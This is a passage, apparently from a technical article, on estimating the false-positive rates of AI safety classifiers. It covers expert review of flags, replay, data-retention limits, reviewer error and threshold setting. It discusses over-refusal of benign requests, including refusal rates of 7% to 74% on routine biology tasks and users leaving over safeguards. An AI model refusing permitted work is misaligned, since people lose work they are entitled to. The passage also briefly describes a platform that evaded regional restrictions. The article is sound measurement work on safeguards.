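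The flag rate is an upper limit only on false positives that the system logs as flags, which do not include the model's own refusals. A claim about the whole system also requires finding these refusals, for example with a program that searches the model's answers. If the program misses some, the exchanges counted as unblocked will include false positives, and the flag rate will no longer be an upper limit on the system's false-positive rate.

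Developers need expert review when the flag rate is well above the FPR limit they want to claim. For example, a classifier in a product for security testers might flag 0.5% of exchanges. To claim an FPR of at most 0.1%, the developer has to show that at most a fifth of those flags are wrong. If experts judge 60 of 400 flags benign, the upper bound on the benign share is about 18% and the upper bound on the FPR is about 0.09%, just low enough to support the claim. Without the review, the developer could claim only that the FPR is at most about 0.5%.

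Sensitive strata have the same problem, and the policy may also cover so much of their traffic that prevalence can't be ignored. Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 of 10,000 biology exchanges, and experts find that half of a random sample of flags is benign. That implies about 1,000 false positives. To estimate the total number of benign exchanges, the experts also need to read a random sample of the 8,000 that passed. If the policy covers 25 of 400 sampled exchanges, it covers about 500 of the 8,000, which leaves about 7,500 benign exchanges that passed. The FPR is then 1,000 / 8,500, or about 11.8%, whereas dividing by all 10,000 exchanges would give 10%.

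*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams silence false alarms in their detection rules, checked its own detector with a stratified sample. A rater labelled 60 items that the detector had flagged and 15 from each of four groups that it had not. The study then scaled the misses in each group by the group's size in the full collection. Fifteen items per group is a small sample, since a group with no misses among 15 could still have a miss rate of 18%.

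Reviewers who miss errors also have to read more of the passed exchanges. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many transcripts reviewers must read without finding a flaw to rule out one that affects 5% of transcripts. Perfect reviewers would need 59, reviewers who catch 80% of flaws about 75, and an automated scanner that catches half about 120.

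This extra reading is not worthwhile for the ordinary traffic in the first example. If experts read 400 passed exchanges and found nothing harmful, up to 0.75% of all passed exchanges could still be harmful. Missing as many as 75,000 harmful exchanges would matter a great deal for safety, but accounting for them would raise the FPR only from 0.0425% to 0.0428%.

Tests before launch also depend on experts, because the flag rate can be far above the FPR on a test set with many harmful items. The developer can partly avoid this problem by using real traffic before launch, in one of two ways.

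### Shadow deployment and replay

In a shadow deployment, the new classifier runs on live traffic and the system records its flags without acting on them. Users don't notice the classifier, so it doesn't change their behavior. The model also finishes its answer, so an expert reviewer can judge the whole exchange. An output classifier that acts on its flags cuts the answer off when it fires, and the reviewer has to guess the rest.

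The drawback is that a classifier in shadow mode provides no protection, so a developer will usually leave the old classifier active in the meantime. When the old classifier blocks an exchange, the new one receives only part of it and none of the questions the user would have asked next.

Replay uses logged traffic instead. For a classifier that reads only requests, the developer runs last month's requests through it and counts the flags. Classifiers that read answers are harder to replay, because a new model would have answered differently. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. The developer removes identifying details from real conversations, cuts each one off at a certain point, and has the new model write the next answer. Automated checks then count the unwanted behaviour. After release, the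 developer runs the same checks on live traffic to check the estimate.

A developer could estimate an FPR the same way, by running the new classifier on these answers and having experts review a random sample of those it flags. The developer can also replay the logs to compare several versions of a classifier on identical traffic. A shadow deployment allows this comparison only if all the versions run at once.

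Replay generates only the next answer. The user's later messages in the log respond to what the old model wrote, so the log doesn't show how a conversation with the new model would have continued. Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Some classifiers also need more than text. The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' system reads the internal activations of the model it guards, so a replay has to run every exchange through that model again.

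### Traffic that nobody may read

Reviewing flags requires permission to read the flagged exchanges, which the developer doesn't have for many business customers. Under "zero data retention", a developer deletes prompts and answers as soon as it has processed them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across many requests under these terms. When the system flags something, OpenAI learns only the category and severity, and its staff can't see the content unless the customer chooses to share it.

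Anthropic expanded its data retention in June 2026, then partly reversed the change. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, customers who previously had zero retention must let the company keep their exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days. Staff can't read these exchanges by default, but a few approved reviewers can through a controlled process, for example when an automated system has flagged the content. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic gave identifying false positives as one reason for keeping the data. Reviewing flagged exchanges fits these rules fairly well, but labelling random traffic would require opening thousands of conversations that no system had flagged.

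Many customers objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a replacement in which the data can stay in the customer's own cloud storage and the customer's staff review any flagged data. Anthropic acknowledges there that human review still helps to clear false positives. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention. For this part of the traffic, the developer may be able to count flags but can't find out how many were wrong unless customers review a sample under the same policy and report the totals.

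When reviewers can't read some of the flagged traffic, the FPR estimate becomes a wider range, but it still has an upper limit. For example, suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 flags in the first example come from customers whose data nobody is allowed to read, and 85% of the other 3,000 are benign. If all the unreadable flags were correct, there were 2,550 false alarms and the FPR is about 0.026%. If they were all wrong, there were 4,550 false alarms and the FPR is about 0.046%. Even the higher figure is below 0.1%, so a developer could still promise an FPR of at most 0.1%.

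It is risky to assume that the unreadable flags resemble the readable ones, because the customers who insist on zero retention include banks, hospitals and law firms, whose questions differ from those of the general public. Replay has a similar gap. OpenAI's simulations used about 1.3 million conversations, all from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. This excludes people who opt out, who may well do so because their work is confidential.

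### Users who rephrase or leave

Once a classifier starts blocking, it changes the traffic that the developer measures, because many blocked users try again. Suppose a million people each ask one benign question and the classifier blocks 1,000 of the questions, an FPR of 0.1%. If those 1,000 users each rephrase their question twice and are blocked both times, the log contains 3,000 false alarms in 1,002,000 exchanges, or 0.3%, even though the classifier is no worse and the same number of people are affected. Counting only the first attempt at each question, or counting affected users, avoids this inflation.

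Rerouting can lower the measured rate. If a long document in a conversation with Fable 5 would trigger the classifier in ten exchanges in a row, a shadow deployment records ten false alarms. The live system may record only one, because the weaker model takes over at the first flag. The user still gets the weaker model for all ten exchanges. Shadow and live figures for the same classifier can therefore differ by a large factor, and a developer should not compare them as evidence of progress.

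The measured rate falls when users who get many false alarms leave. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards. One founder's remark doesn't show how common this is. But suppose that, of the 4,250 false alarms in the first example, 3,000 came from 100,000 biology exchanges (an FPR of 3%) and 1,250 from the other 9,900,000. If half the biology users leave, 2,750 false alarms remain in 9,950,000 exchanges. Without any change to the classifier, the overall FPR drops by about a third, from 0.0425% to 0.028%.

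A developer can guard against this by weighting each stratum's FPR by its share of traffic before blocking began. In the example, biology keeps its weight of 1%, and the overall FPR stays at 0.0425%. The developer should also watch the volume of benign requests in each stratum, because a sudden drop in biology questions after launch is itself a warning sign.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between releases. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of Claude Code, its programming tool, will see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the drop comes from a policy change, because the new model is allowed to search software for vulnerabilities and the old one was not. Users may also have changed what they ask for. Replaying the same logged sessions through both versions of the safeguards would hold user behaviour constant, and expert review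 under a single policy would separate the effect of the policy change from the gain in accuracy.

### Launch traffic

Even a careful measurement before launch reflects the users of an earlier product. A more capable model attracts new kinds of work, and in its first weeks journalists, benchmark testers and people curious about what the safeguards will block also use it. Traffic also varies with the time of year. A shadow deployment that runs through December, as Cunningham and colleagues' did, probably includes less office work than one in March.

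When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic gave a figure of under 5% of sessions, based on what it called "early data". Data available on launch day must come from before the general release, when only early customers and internal users had access. The figure may have held up for traffic after the release, but it could not have been based on that traffic.

It is safer to treat any figure from before launch as a forecast and to repeat the measurement in the first weeks after launch, with the same definitions and review procedure. A gradual release helps because the developer can check the flag rate on the first few percent of users before everyone else joins. Measuring the flag rate takes hours, and reviewing a few hundred flags takes perhaps a week.

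### Measuring from outside

Outsiders have neither the traffic nor the flag log, so they have to send their own prompts. Counting the flags then takes care. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that in Anthropic's own apps, another model answered the flagged prompts. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have counted no flags. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal.

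A tester's account may also get different treatment from an ordinary user's. Anthropic says it considers "a range of account trust signals" as part of its work to reduce false positives. If these signals affect the classifier's decisions, a new account that sends thousands of odd prompts could be flagged more often than a long-standing customer's. A test with bare prompts also leaves out the memory and files that the classifiers would check for a real user.

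The best substitute for production prompts is a public collection of real conversations such as WildChat. OpenAI's alignment team found that its models' misbehaviour rates on WildChat were "surprisingly predictive" of their rates in production, for kinds of misbehaviour whose rates spanned four orders of magnitude. With 100,000 conversations, the team could detect rates down to about 0.001%.

This is encouraging, though it concerns the models' behaviour and not classifier flags. A comparison over such a wide range can also look very good when individual rates are off by a factor of two or three, which was roughly the gap between WildChat and production for one of Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers. With an error of that size, we could still distinguish an FPR of 0.05% from one of 1%, but not from one of 0.1%.

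An outsider can also use flag review on WildChat. Sending 100,000 conversations through a system and reviewing the 50 or so it flags takes a few hours of expert time and gives a range like the smaller developer's 0.031% to 0.058%. That range applies to WildChat, and extending it to the product's own users requires judgement.

The alternative is to use a set of cases that the tester has labelled in advance, as in *SITO* (2026), an outside test of a commercial service that screens text for harm. *SITO* counts a case as flagged only if the service recommends some action, such as blocking the message or sending it to a moderator. This gives an FPR for the test cases, but moderators also want to know how many of their flags will be wrong. That depends on the prevalence of harm in real traffic, which only the service's customers can see. *SITO* therefore assumes prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10% and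 calculates a cautious precision for each, using the lower limit on the share of harmful cases caught and the upper limit on the FPR. The result depends heavily on the assumed prevalence. With limits of 90% and 1%, for instance, precision would be at least 48% at a prevalence of 1% and at least 91% at 10%.

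## Using experts to decide what is benign

Every estimate from flagged traffic so far has treated the experts' verdicts as correct. But experts make mistakes and sometimes disagree about what a policy covers. Shrestha and Dahal (2026), in *What FDA Reviewers Will Ask About Your Sensitivity/Specificity Sample Size*, warn makers of medical devices that a larger sample can't correct errors in the reference standard, the procedure that determines which patients have the condition. For a safety classifier, the reference standard is expert adjudication, and at false-positive rates near 0.05%, adjudication errors can easily exceed the sampling error.

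### A review protocol

According to Shrestha and Dahal, device makers should explain who determined the ground truth, what information they used, how they resolved disagreements, and whether the device's own output contributed to that decision. A developer can decide the same things for a classifier before anyone reads an item.

Reviewers need a written policy detailed enough to cover cases its writers never considered. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to write it. Security experts wrote prompts they expected to be benign, dual-use or malicious, and proposed parameters for classifying them. They then looked for counterexamples, which were prompts that received the same labels under these parameters but that a reasonable policy might treat differently. Each counterexample shows where the rules need another distinction.

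A review form makes the policy easier to apply consistently. *Dual-Use Quickscan*, a web tool for life scientists, breaks the dual-use judgement into yes/no questions, each with an explanation and typical examples from the literature. A form for classifier flags could include questions such as whether the request concerns an organism the policy lists and whether the model's answer goes beyond textbook knowledge. When two reviewers disagree, comparing their forms shows which questions they answered differently.

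The reviewers also need to know the field. A general content moderator may not be able to tell a routine question about cell culture from one about making a virus more dangerous. But a virologist who hasn't studied the policy will label items by personal judgement of the risk. Experts should therefore practise first on items with agreed answers.

Reviewers should not see the classifier's decision or its score. An answer that stops mid-sentence or carries a fallback model's name can also reveal the decision. Exchanges flagged in a shadow deployment have neither problem.

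Hiding the classifier's decision from reviewers is pointless if every exchange they see was flagged. The developer should therefore mix in unflagged exchanges and tell reviewers that the set contains both. If the unflagged exchanges are chosen at random, reviewers will soon learn to recognize them by topic, such as recipes rather than toxicology. Unflagged exchanges on the same topics as the flagged ones, with scores just below the threshold, are harder to distinguish. These exchanges are not a random sample of unflagged traffic, so reviewers' verdicts on them can't be used directly to estimate how much harm the classifier misses.

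Two reviewers then read each item independently, and a third reads the items they disagree on. Each reviewer can choose "benign", "harmful" or "undecidable", and must give a reason for choosing "undecidable". The reason is sometimes a gap in the policy, which its writers can fix for the next round, and sometimes a missing fact, such as what an attached file contained.

The developer should report the FPR with undecidable items counted both ways. If experts review 400 flags from the earlier classifier, which flagged 0.05% of traffic, and judge 320 benign, 40 harmful and 40 undecidable, the FPR is 0.040% if the undecidable items are harmful and 0.045% if they are benign. This difference hardly matters for ordinary traffic, but it can be much larger for the biology questions in the last section, where the classifier flagged 2,000 of 10,000 exchanges and about 7,500 benign ones passed. If experts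 judge 35% of those flags benign and 30% undecidable, the FPR lies between 8.5% (700 of 8,200) and 14.8% (1,300 of 8,800).

Dropping the undecidable items to get a single figure assumes that they resemble the items the experts could decide. Shrestha and Dahal note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns against dropping equivocal results from diagnostic tests in the same way, because this is likely to bias the estimate.

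### Harmful items in a benign test set

Label errors do the most damage when a developer tests a classifier on a set that is supposed to be entirely benign. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 items, or 0.1%, are actually harmful. The classifier catches 95 of them and also flags 50 of the 99,900 benign items. Its true FPR is 0.05%, but the test shows 145 flags in 100,000 items, or 0.145%. In general,

apparent FPR = (1 − *c*) × FPR + *c* × *d*,

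where *c* is the harmful share of the set and *d* is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches.

The second term doesn't shrink as the classifier gets better at avoiding false alarms. Even a perfect classifier would show an apparent FPR of 0.1% on this set, just as it would show a rate above zero on OR-Bench because of the toxic prompts there. Missing harmful items also makes the apparent FPR look better. If the classifier caught only 60 of the 100 harmful items, its apparent FPR would fall from 0.145% to 0.11%.

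If the true rate is 0.05%, contamination will inflate the estimate by more than a tenth when more than about one item in 19,000 is harmful. Few labelled collections are likely to be that clean. Unlabelled ordinary traffic may come closer if only 0.01% of it is harmful, as in the example of a million exchanges.

Screening can also remove benign items by mistake, which can make the FPR look too low. Suppose reviewers screen 100,000 benign items and wrongly discard 100 as harmful. The classifier might flag 50 of the original 100,000, including 30 of the discarded items, because those mostly look dangerous. The remaining 99,900 items then produce only 20 false alarms, and the FPR appears to be 0.02% instead of 0.05%.

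Many expert-labelled test sets deliberately screen out contested items. In *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently reviewed 300 candidate cybersecurity requests and then discussed their disagreements. Only requests that all three accepted could enter the final set of 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) used 15 experts with PhDs to write 542 biology prompts, and required consensus after three rounds of review. These rules give the trustworthy labels needed to compare models, but they also remove some of the items a classifier is most likely to get wrong. A developer who estimates an FPR from a random sample of flags has to keep such items.

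Experts can correct for contamination by rereading only the 145 flagged items, along with some decoys, rather than checking all 100,000 labels. Removing the 95 harmful items leaves 50 false alarms among about 99,900 items, which gives the correct false-positive rate.

### Errors in reviewing flags

When experts review only flagged items, as in the last section, nobody labels the rest of the traffic, so labeling mistakes there cannot add false alarms. Mistakes in labeling flagged items have a limited effect because the benign share of flags is multiplied by a small flag rate. If experts get that share wrong by one percentage point and the flag rate is 0.05%, the estimated FPR changes by 0.0005 percentage points. By contrast, if 1% of the items in a supposedly benign test set are harmful, they could add almost one percentage point to the measured FPR.

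A reviewer who calls a benign flag harmful hides a false alarm and lowers the estimated FPR, while one who calls a harmful flag benign raises it. Suppose that 366 of 400 sampled flags are benign and 34 are harmful, and that reviewers correctly label about 92% of the benign flags and 90% of the harmful ones. They would call about 29 benign flags harmful and about three harmful flags benign, so they would count 340 flags as benign, or 85% of the sample, instead of 366. When most flags are false alarms, the estimate therefore depends mainly on how well reviewers recognize benign items.

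Knowing about the flag is likely to distort that kind of judgement. A reviewer who knows that the system stopped an exchange may look for a reason, and a biology question nearly always contains a word that could serve as one. Researchers who evaluate medical tests call the general problem incorporation bias, because the test's result becomes part of the standard used to judge it.

Hiding the classifier's output from reviewers may deprive them of useful evidence. Mohl and colleagues, who searched AI agents' transcripts for flaws in benchmarks, let human graders see the automated scanner's output in the final test but not during development. The scanner found some problems that the graders would have struggled to notice alone, but the graders may have agreed with it partly because they had read its reasoning. A developer can get independent verdicts and still use the evidence in the classifier's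 output by having reviewers record a verdict before they see it and any change afterwards. Only the first verdict should count towards the FPR, and the changes show how strongly the output influences reviewers.

Getting second opinions on only some verdicts causes a similar bias. A team might double-check only the flags that the first reviewer called benign, because those verdicts count against the classifier. In the example, a second reviewer with the same accuracy would reread 340 items and overturn about 30 of them, but would not see the 29 benign flags that the first reviewer called harmful. If the second verdict stands, the benign share falls to about 78%, even further from the true 91.5%.

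Having two reviewers read every item and a third settle disagreements works much better than reading it once. If the three reviewers err independently, the majority correctly labels about 98% of benign flags and 97% of harmful ones, and the observed benign share is 90%. The third reviewer sees about 60 of the 400 items. At five minutes per reading, the whole review takes about 72 hours instead of 33. The gain is smaller if reviewers misunderstand the same clause of the policy, because a majority vote can't correct an error they share.

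### Correcting for imperfect reviewers

If the developer knows how often reviewers are right, it can correct the benign share without more readings. Let *a* be the share of flags that reviewers judge benign, and *b* the share that are truly benign. Reviewers recognize a share *s* of benign items and a share *t* of harmful ones. The items they call benign are the benign ones they recognize plus the harmful ones they miss, so

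*a* = *b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *t*).

Solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*a* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With 85% judged benign, *s* = 92% and *t* = 90%, the estimated benign share is 0.75 / 0.82, or about 91%, which raises the estimated FPR from 0.0425% to about 0.046%.

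When few flags are benign, the correction lowers the estimated FPR instead of raising it. In the earlier product for security testers, the classifier flagged 0.5% of exchanges, and experts judged 15% of those flags benign. With the same reviewer accuracies, the corrected benign share is 0.05 / 0.82, or 6%, and the estimated FPR drops from 0.075% to 0.03%. This implies that more than half of the apparent false alarms were harmful exchanges that reviewers had wrongly cleared. The estimate is sensitive to reviewer accuracy. If reviewers recognized only 85% of harmful exchanges, the corrected benign share would be zero.

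The correction also widens the interval. If the reviewers' accuracies were known exactly, the 95% interval for the 91% estimate would run from about 87% to 96%. In practice the developer has to measure them, usually by mixing in test items that an expert panel has already labeled. With 100 benign and 100 harmful test items, the interval runs from about 84% to 99%, and most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about *s*. Adding benign test items would narrow the interval here, but adding harmful ones would make almost no difference.

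Test items are often too easy. Experts might recognize 98% of clearly benign test items but only 92% of benign flags, because the classifier flags benign items that look dangerous. Using 98% in the formula leaves the benign share at 85%, when using 92% would have raised it by more than six points. Earlier flags that have since been settled are better test items than prompts from a benchmark that kept only those every expert accepted.

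The formula sometimes gives a share above 100% or below zero. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but a share far outside the possible range suggests that the assumed accuracies don't apply to the flags. A developer should publish the uncorrected figure next to the corrected one, along with the accuracies used.

### High agreement with a low kappa

Without items of known status, the developer can at least measure how often reviewers agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if two reviewers gave each verdict at their usual rates but otherwise at random:

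κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of one means perfect agreement, and zero means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here is an invented result for two reviewers and 1,000 items.

| | Reviewer B: harmful | Reviewer B: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: harmful | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Reviewer A: benign | 20 | 965 | 985 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

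The reviewers agree on 970 items, or 97%. By chance, they would both say "harmful" 0.04% of the time (1.5% × 2.5%) and both say "benign" 96.04% of the time (98.5% × 97.5%), for a total of 96.08%. Kappa is therefore 0.92 / 3.92, or about 0.24. If each reviewer had called half of the items harmful, the same 97% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.94.

*Code as a Weapon* (2026), a collection of malicious-code prompts with consensus labels, cites two 1990 papers titled "High agreement but low kappa", in which Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this paradox. The low kappa reflects real disagreement that the 97% figure obscures. Of the 35 items that at least one reviewer called harmful, the reviewers agreed on only five.

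Kappa is still a poor way to compare reviews of different material. Two independent reviewers with the accuracies used above (92% and 90%) would have a kappa of 0.67 on a set that is half harmful, 0.41 on the sample of flags, and nearly zero on ordinary traffic with a prevalence of 0.01%, even though their skill is the same in all three cases. Publishing the full table and reporting agreement separately for each verdict is more informative. Agreement on harmful verdicts is twice the number of items both reviewers called harmful, divided by the sum of their individual harmful verdicts, which gives 10 / 40, or 25%. The same calculation for benign verdicts gives 98.5%.

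### How far experts agree about dual use

For biology, some of the best evidence on how much experts agree comes from *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025). The study asked 18 experienced reviewers of dual-use research to assess up to four real student projects each, including a fungus engineered to kill cockroaches and bacteria engineered to make psilocybin. Eight to 11 experts assessed each project. They read a background packet of four to eight pages, worked through questions adapted from US government guidance, and rated overall dual-use risk from 1 to 5. For some projects, the ratings spanned four of the five levels. The experts also disagreed substantially about what each team should do to manage the risks.

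The experts also disagreed about the field as a whole. Greene and colleagues gave participants the US government's definition of dual-use research of concern and asked what share of current synthetic biology research could meet it. The experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100%. They averaged 46%, close to the 48% average in a comparison group of students, but varied more than the students' answers. Training and a shared definition were evidently not enough to make the experts agree.

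The study probably overstates how much reviewers of classifier flags would disagree. Greene and colleagues chose projects that merited review and that they expected experts to assess differently. The experts also worked alone, whereas US institutions review such research in groups, and rating a risk from 1 to 5 is harder than deciding whether a written rule covers a question. The samples were also small. Even so, a definition based on what research could "reasonably" lead to leaves much more to judgement than a list of covered organisms and techniques.

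*Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports kappas for three pairs of annotators who scored models' replies to risky and benign requests. Kappa was 0.74 to 0.82 for whether a reply was an explicit refusal, but only 0.08 to 0.25 for a structured score of intent. Some of that gap could come from uneven categories, which can lower kappa even when annotators usually agree. The annotators agreed perfectly on whether a model had refused a benign prompt. These results suggest that counting refusals is the easy part of measuring an FPR, and that most of the expert time should go to deciding which requests were benign.

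In cybersecurity, the wording of a request often conflicts with its purpose. One question in Yang and colleagues' set comes from someone who wants to test the login limits of what they say is their own website. The experts labelled it high-risk because of the capability requested, despite the stated purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) instead labels prompts benign based on their setting. Its 2,390 prompts come from a national competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so their purpose is defensive even when the wording matches an attacker's. An expert who saw only the text could reasonably label many of them differently.

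The two approaches would give the same classifier different FPRs, so the policy has to specify whether reviewers may consider stated purposes and known settings.

Biology experts draw similar distinctions. Marshall and colleagues describe the threshold of risk as currently "a gradient, not a solid line". They sort their prompts into three groups: 249 about the most dangerous topics, 149 about dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and 144 about related biology that models should always answer, which is the only group that is benign for every user.

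Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) go further in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, arguing that a biosecurity refusal test has no single correct answer. They adapted 61 "Routine" tasks from published research, and 16 combinations of model and software refused between 7% and 74% of them. Wintermute and colleagues caution that the tasks are not perfectly safe and that an ideal system might refuse some, so these refusal rates are not FPRs. They measure how strict a developer has chosen to be. To turn them into an FPR, experts would have to check each task against that developer's policy.

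### A grant application for chikungunya research

Expert knowledge can't always settle whether a request is benign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work was gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. It could help with vaccines and treatments, but it could also make the virus more dangerous.

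Biologists can tell from the application what the researchers planned to do, but not why. The text suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. This affiliation was one reason Anthropic investigated further. It found that the request would normally have passed through a platform that evaded its regional restrictions and served dozens of life scientists. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's developer redirected biology prompts to more permissive models.

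Even then the purpose of the research remained unknown. Anthropic says it is not claiming that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, as saying that they don't know whether the research "was meant to be weaponised". Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programs, reviewed the report before publication and had much the same evidence about the biology cases as Klein. He was less cautious, describing the findings as examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI.

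Affiliation alone doesn't establish whether work is benign either. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A reviewer who treated affiliation with these institutions as proof of harmful purpose would mislabel most of this work.

If the policy covers gain-of-function research on such viruses regardless of purpose, experts can confirm from the text that the flag was correct. If the policy permits the research for vaccine development, the item is undecidable, and a third biologist would not help. Reviewers should record separately whether the policy covers the content and whether the purpose appears honest. The chikungunya request would then count as a correct flag in the FPR and as undecidable in any figure for honest users the policy blocks.

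Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use areas, and that safe access will require information about accounts and institutions. Reviewers who see only an exchange have the same limitation. Giving them account information might resolve some undecidable cases, but they would then be judging different evidence from the classifier, and the developer would have to say so when reporting the FPR.

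### Extending expert labels with a model grader

Expert time is scarce, so developers often have language models grade items instead. Weidener and colleagues used three model graders to classify the replies in their protein-design test. No grader came from a company whose models were tested in the main run. They took the majority verdict, or the most restrictive one if all three differed, and sent items with low agreement to human reviewers. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) also relies on a consensus of several models, and criticizes earlier prompt sets for using one annotator or agreement between two.

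Agreement among models doesn't show that they are right, since all of them may react to the same alarming words. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a sample of expert labels to correct the grader's average. For the benign share of flags, the formula is

estimate = *G* + (*e* − *g*),

where *G* is the share of all flags that the grader calls benign, and *e* and *g* are the shares that the experts and the grader call benign in the same random sample. The difference *e* − *g* estimates the grader's bias.

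Suppose the grader labels 80% of the 5,000 flags from the earlier example as benign. In a random sample of 400 of those flags, the experts label 340 (85%) as benign and the grader labels 324 (81%) as benign. The estimated benign share of all the flags is 80% + (85% − 81%) = 84%, which gives an FPR of 0.042%.

The gain in accuracy depends on how often the grader and the experts disagree about individual items. The variance of the estimate is approximately

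variance of (expert verdict − grader verdict) / *n*,

with "benign" scored as one and "harmful" as zero, and *n* the number of expert-reviewed items. It is slightly smaller here because the sample includes 8% of all the flags. If the experts and the grader disagree on 32 of the 400 items, with the experts alone saying "benign" on 24 and the grader alone on eight, the margin of error is 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the experts alone. The grader has made 400 expert reviews worth about 620. If they disagreed on only eight items, split evenly, the 400 reviews would be worth about 1,800.

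The expert sample has to come from the flagged exchanges. A random sample of 400 exchanges from all traffic would have only about a one-in-five chance of including even one flagged exchange, so it would provide almost no information about how the grader handles them.

The main danger is that the grader and the classifier will make the same mistakes. The benign items in the flagged set are ones the classifier has already misclassified, and a similar grader will misclassify many of them too. A grader can easily end up similar by accident. For example, one that applied the constitution Anthropic used to develop its biology classifier's training data could repeat the classifier's mistakes.

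Suppose a grader correctly labels about 99% of benign items in ordinary traffic but only 60% of the benign items that the classifier flags, and it mislabels 5% of the harmful flagged items as benign. If 85% of the flagged items are truly benign, the grader labels only 52% of all flagged items benign. A developer who validated the grader on ordinary traffic would see 99% accuracy, skip the expert sample, and report an FPR of 0.026% instead of 0.0425%. A correction estimated from ordinary traffic would hardly help, because the grader's bias on that traffic is tiny.

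If experts read a random sample of flags, prediction-powered inference would still give the right answer on average, because the experts would reveal the 33-percentage-point gap. But the interval would be about 36% wider than if the developer had ignored the grader. A later version of the method weights the grader by how well it predicts the expert verdicts, so a useless grader has almost no effect.

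Sending experts only the items on which the graders and the classifier disagree would remove this protection, because no expert would see the mistakes that both make. Choosing graders from other companies, as Weidener and colleagues did, may reduce these shared mistakes, but only expert labels on a random sample of flags can show how many remain. Without such labels, the developer should report the classifier's disagreement with a model grader under its own name, not as an FPR. Shrestha and Dahal describe a similar distinction for medical tests. When a new test has been compared only with something that is not a reference standard, the FDA recommends reporting "negative percent agreement" instead of specificity, which is one minus the FPR.

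Prediction-powered inference corrects the grader towards the experts, so any mistakes the experts make remain in the estimate. The developer can then correct for those mistakes with the Rogan–Gladen formula. With the accuracies used above, the 84% becomes 0.74 / 0.82, or about 90%, and the FPR becomes 0.045%.

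## Setting the threshold without spoiling the estimate

A safety classifier scores each exchange, and the system flags those that score above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed harm. For the prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic chose thresholds that favoured catching harm, and the system refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

Developers often set a threshold by scoring some benign examples and adjusting it until the classifier flags the intended share. With 10,000 examples and a target of 0.1%, the threshold ends up between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores. The FPR on those examples is then 0.1%, even if the classifier assigns scores at random. Because the procedure guarantees this figure, it can't support a claim about the classifier's FPR.

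On new traffic of the same kind, the true FPR at this threshold has a 46% to 58% chance of exceeding 0.1%, depending on where the threshold lies between the two scores. It has about a 5% chance of exceeding roughly 0.16%.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated the problem with simulated data in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 scores each, about half of them benign. For each data set, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the benign scores. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averaged the FPR over five parts of the benign data, did no better.

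The simulation had one fixed scoring method and one threshold to choose. Real developers also compare versions, which makes the bias worse. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on the same 10,000 benign examples, and each has a true FPR of exactly 0.1%. A single version has about a 3% chance of producing four or fewer false alarms, which would be enough to support a limit of 0.1%. If the versions make independent errors, the chance that at least one does is about 45%. Versions of one classifier share many errors, so the real figure would be lower, but the developer's choice would still favor versions that were lucky on the test as well as those that are better.

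### A separate final set

To support a claim about the false-positive rate, the developer needs a final set of benign examples that were not used to train the classifier, choose between versions or set the threshold. The developer freezes the system, runs it once on this set, and calculates the exact upper bound on the rate from the number of false alarms. If the developer changes the threshold after seeing the result, the set has become another tuning set, and the developer needs a new final set to support the claim.

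A developer with plenty of traffic can do this with little effort by setting the threshold on one week's exchanges and testing it on a later week's, with experts reading only a sample of the flags. Using a later week also shows whether the threshold still works as traffic changes, which a random split of a single week can't show.

### The order-statistic rule

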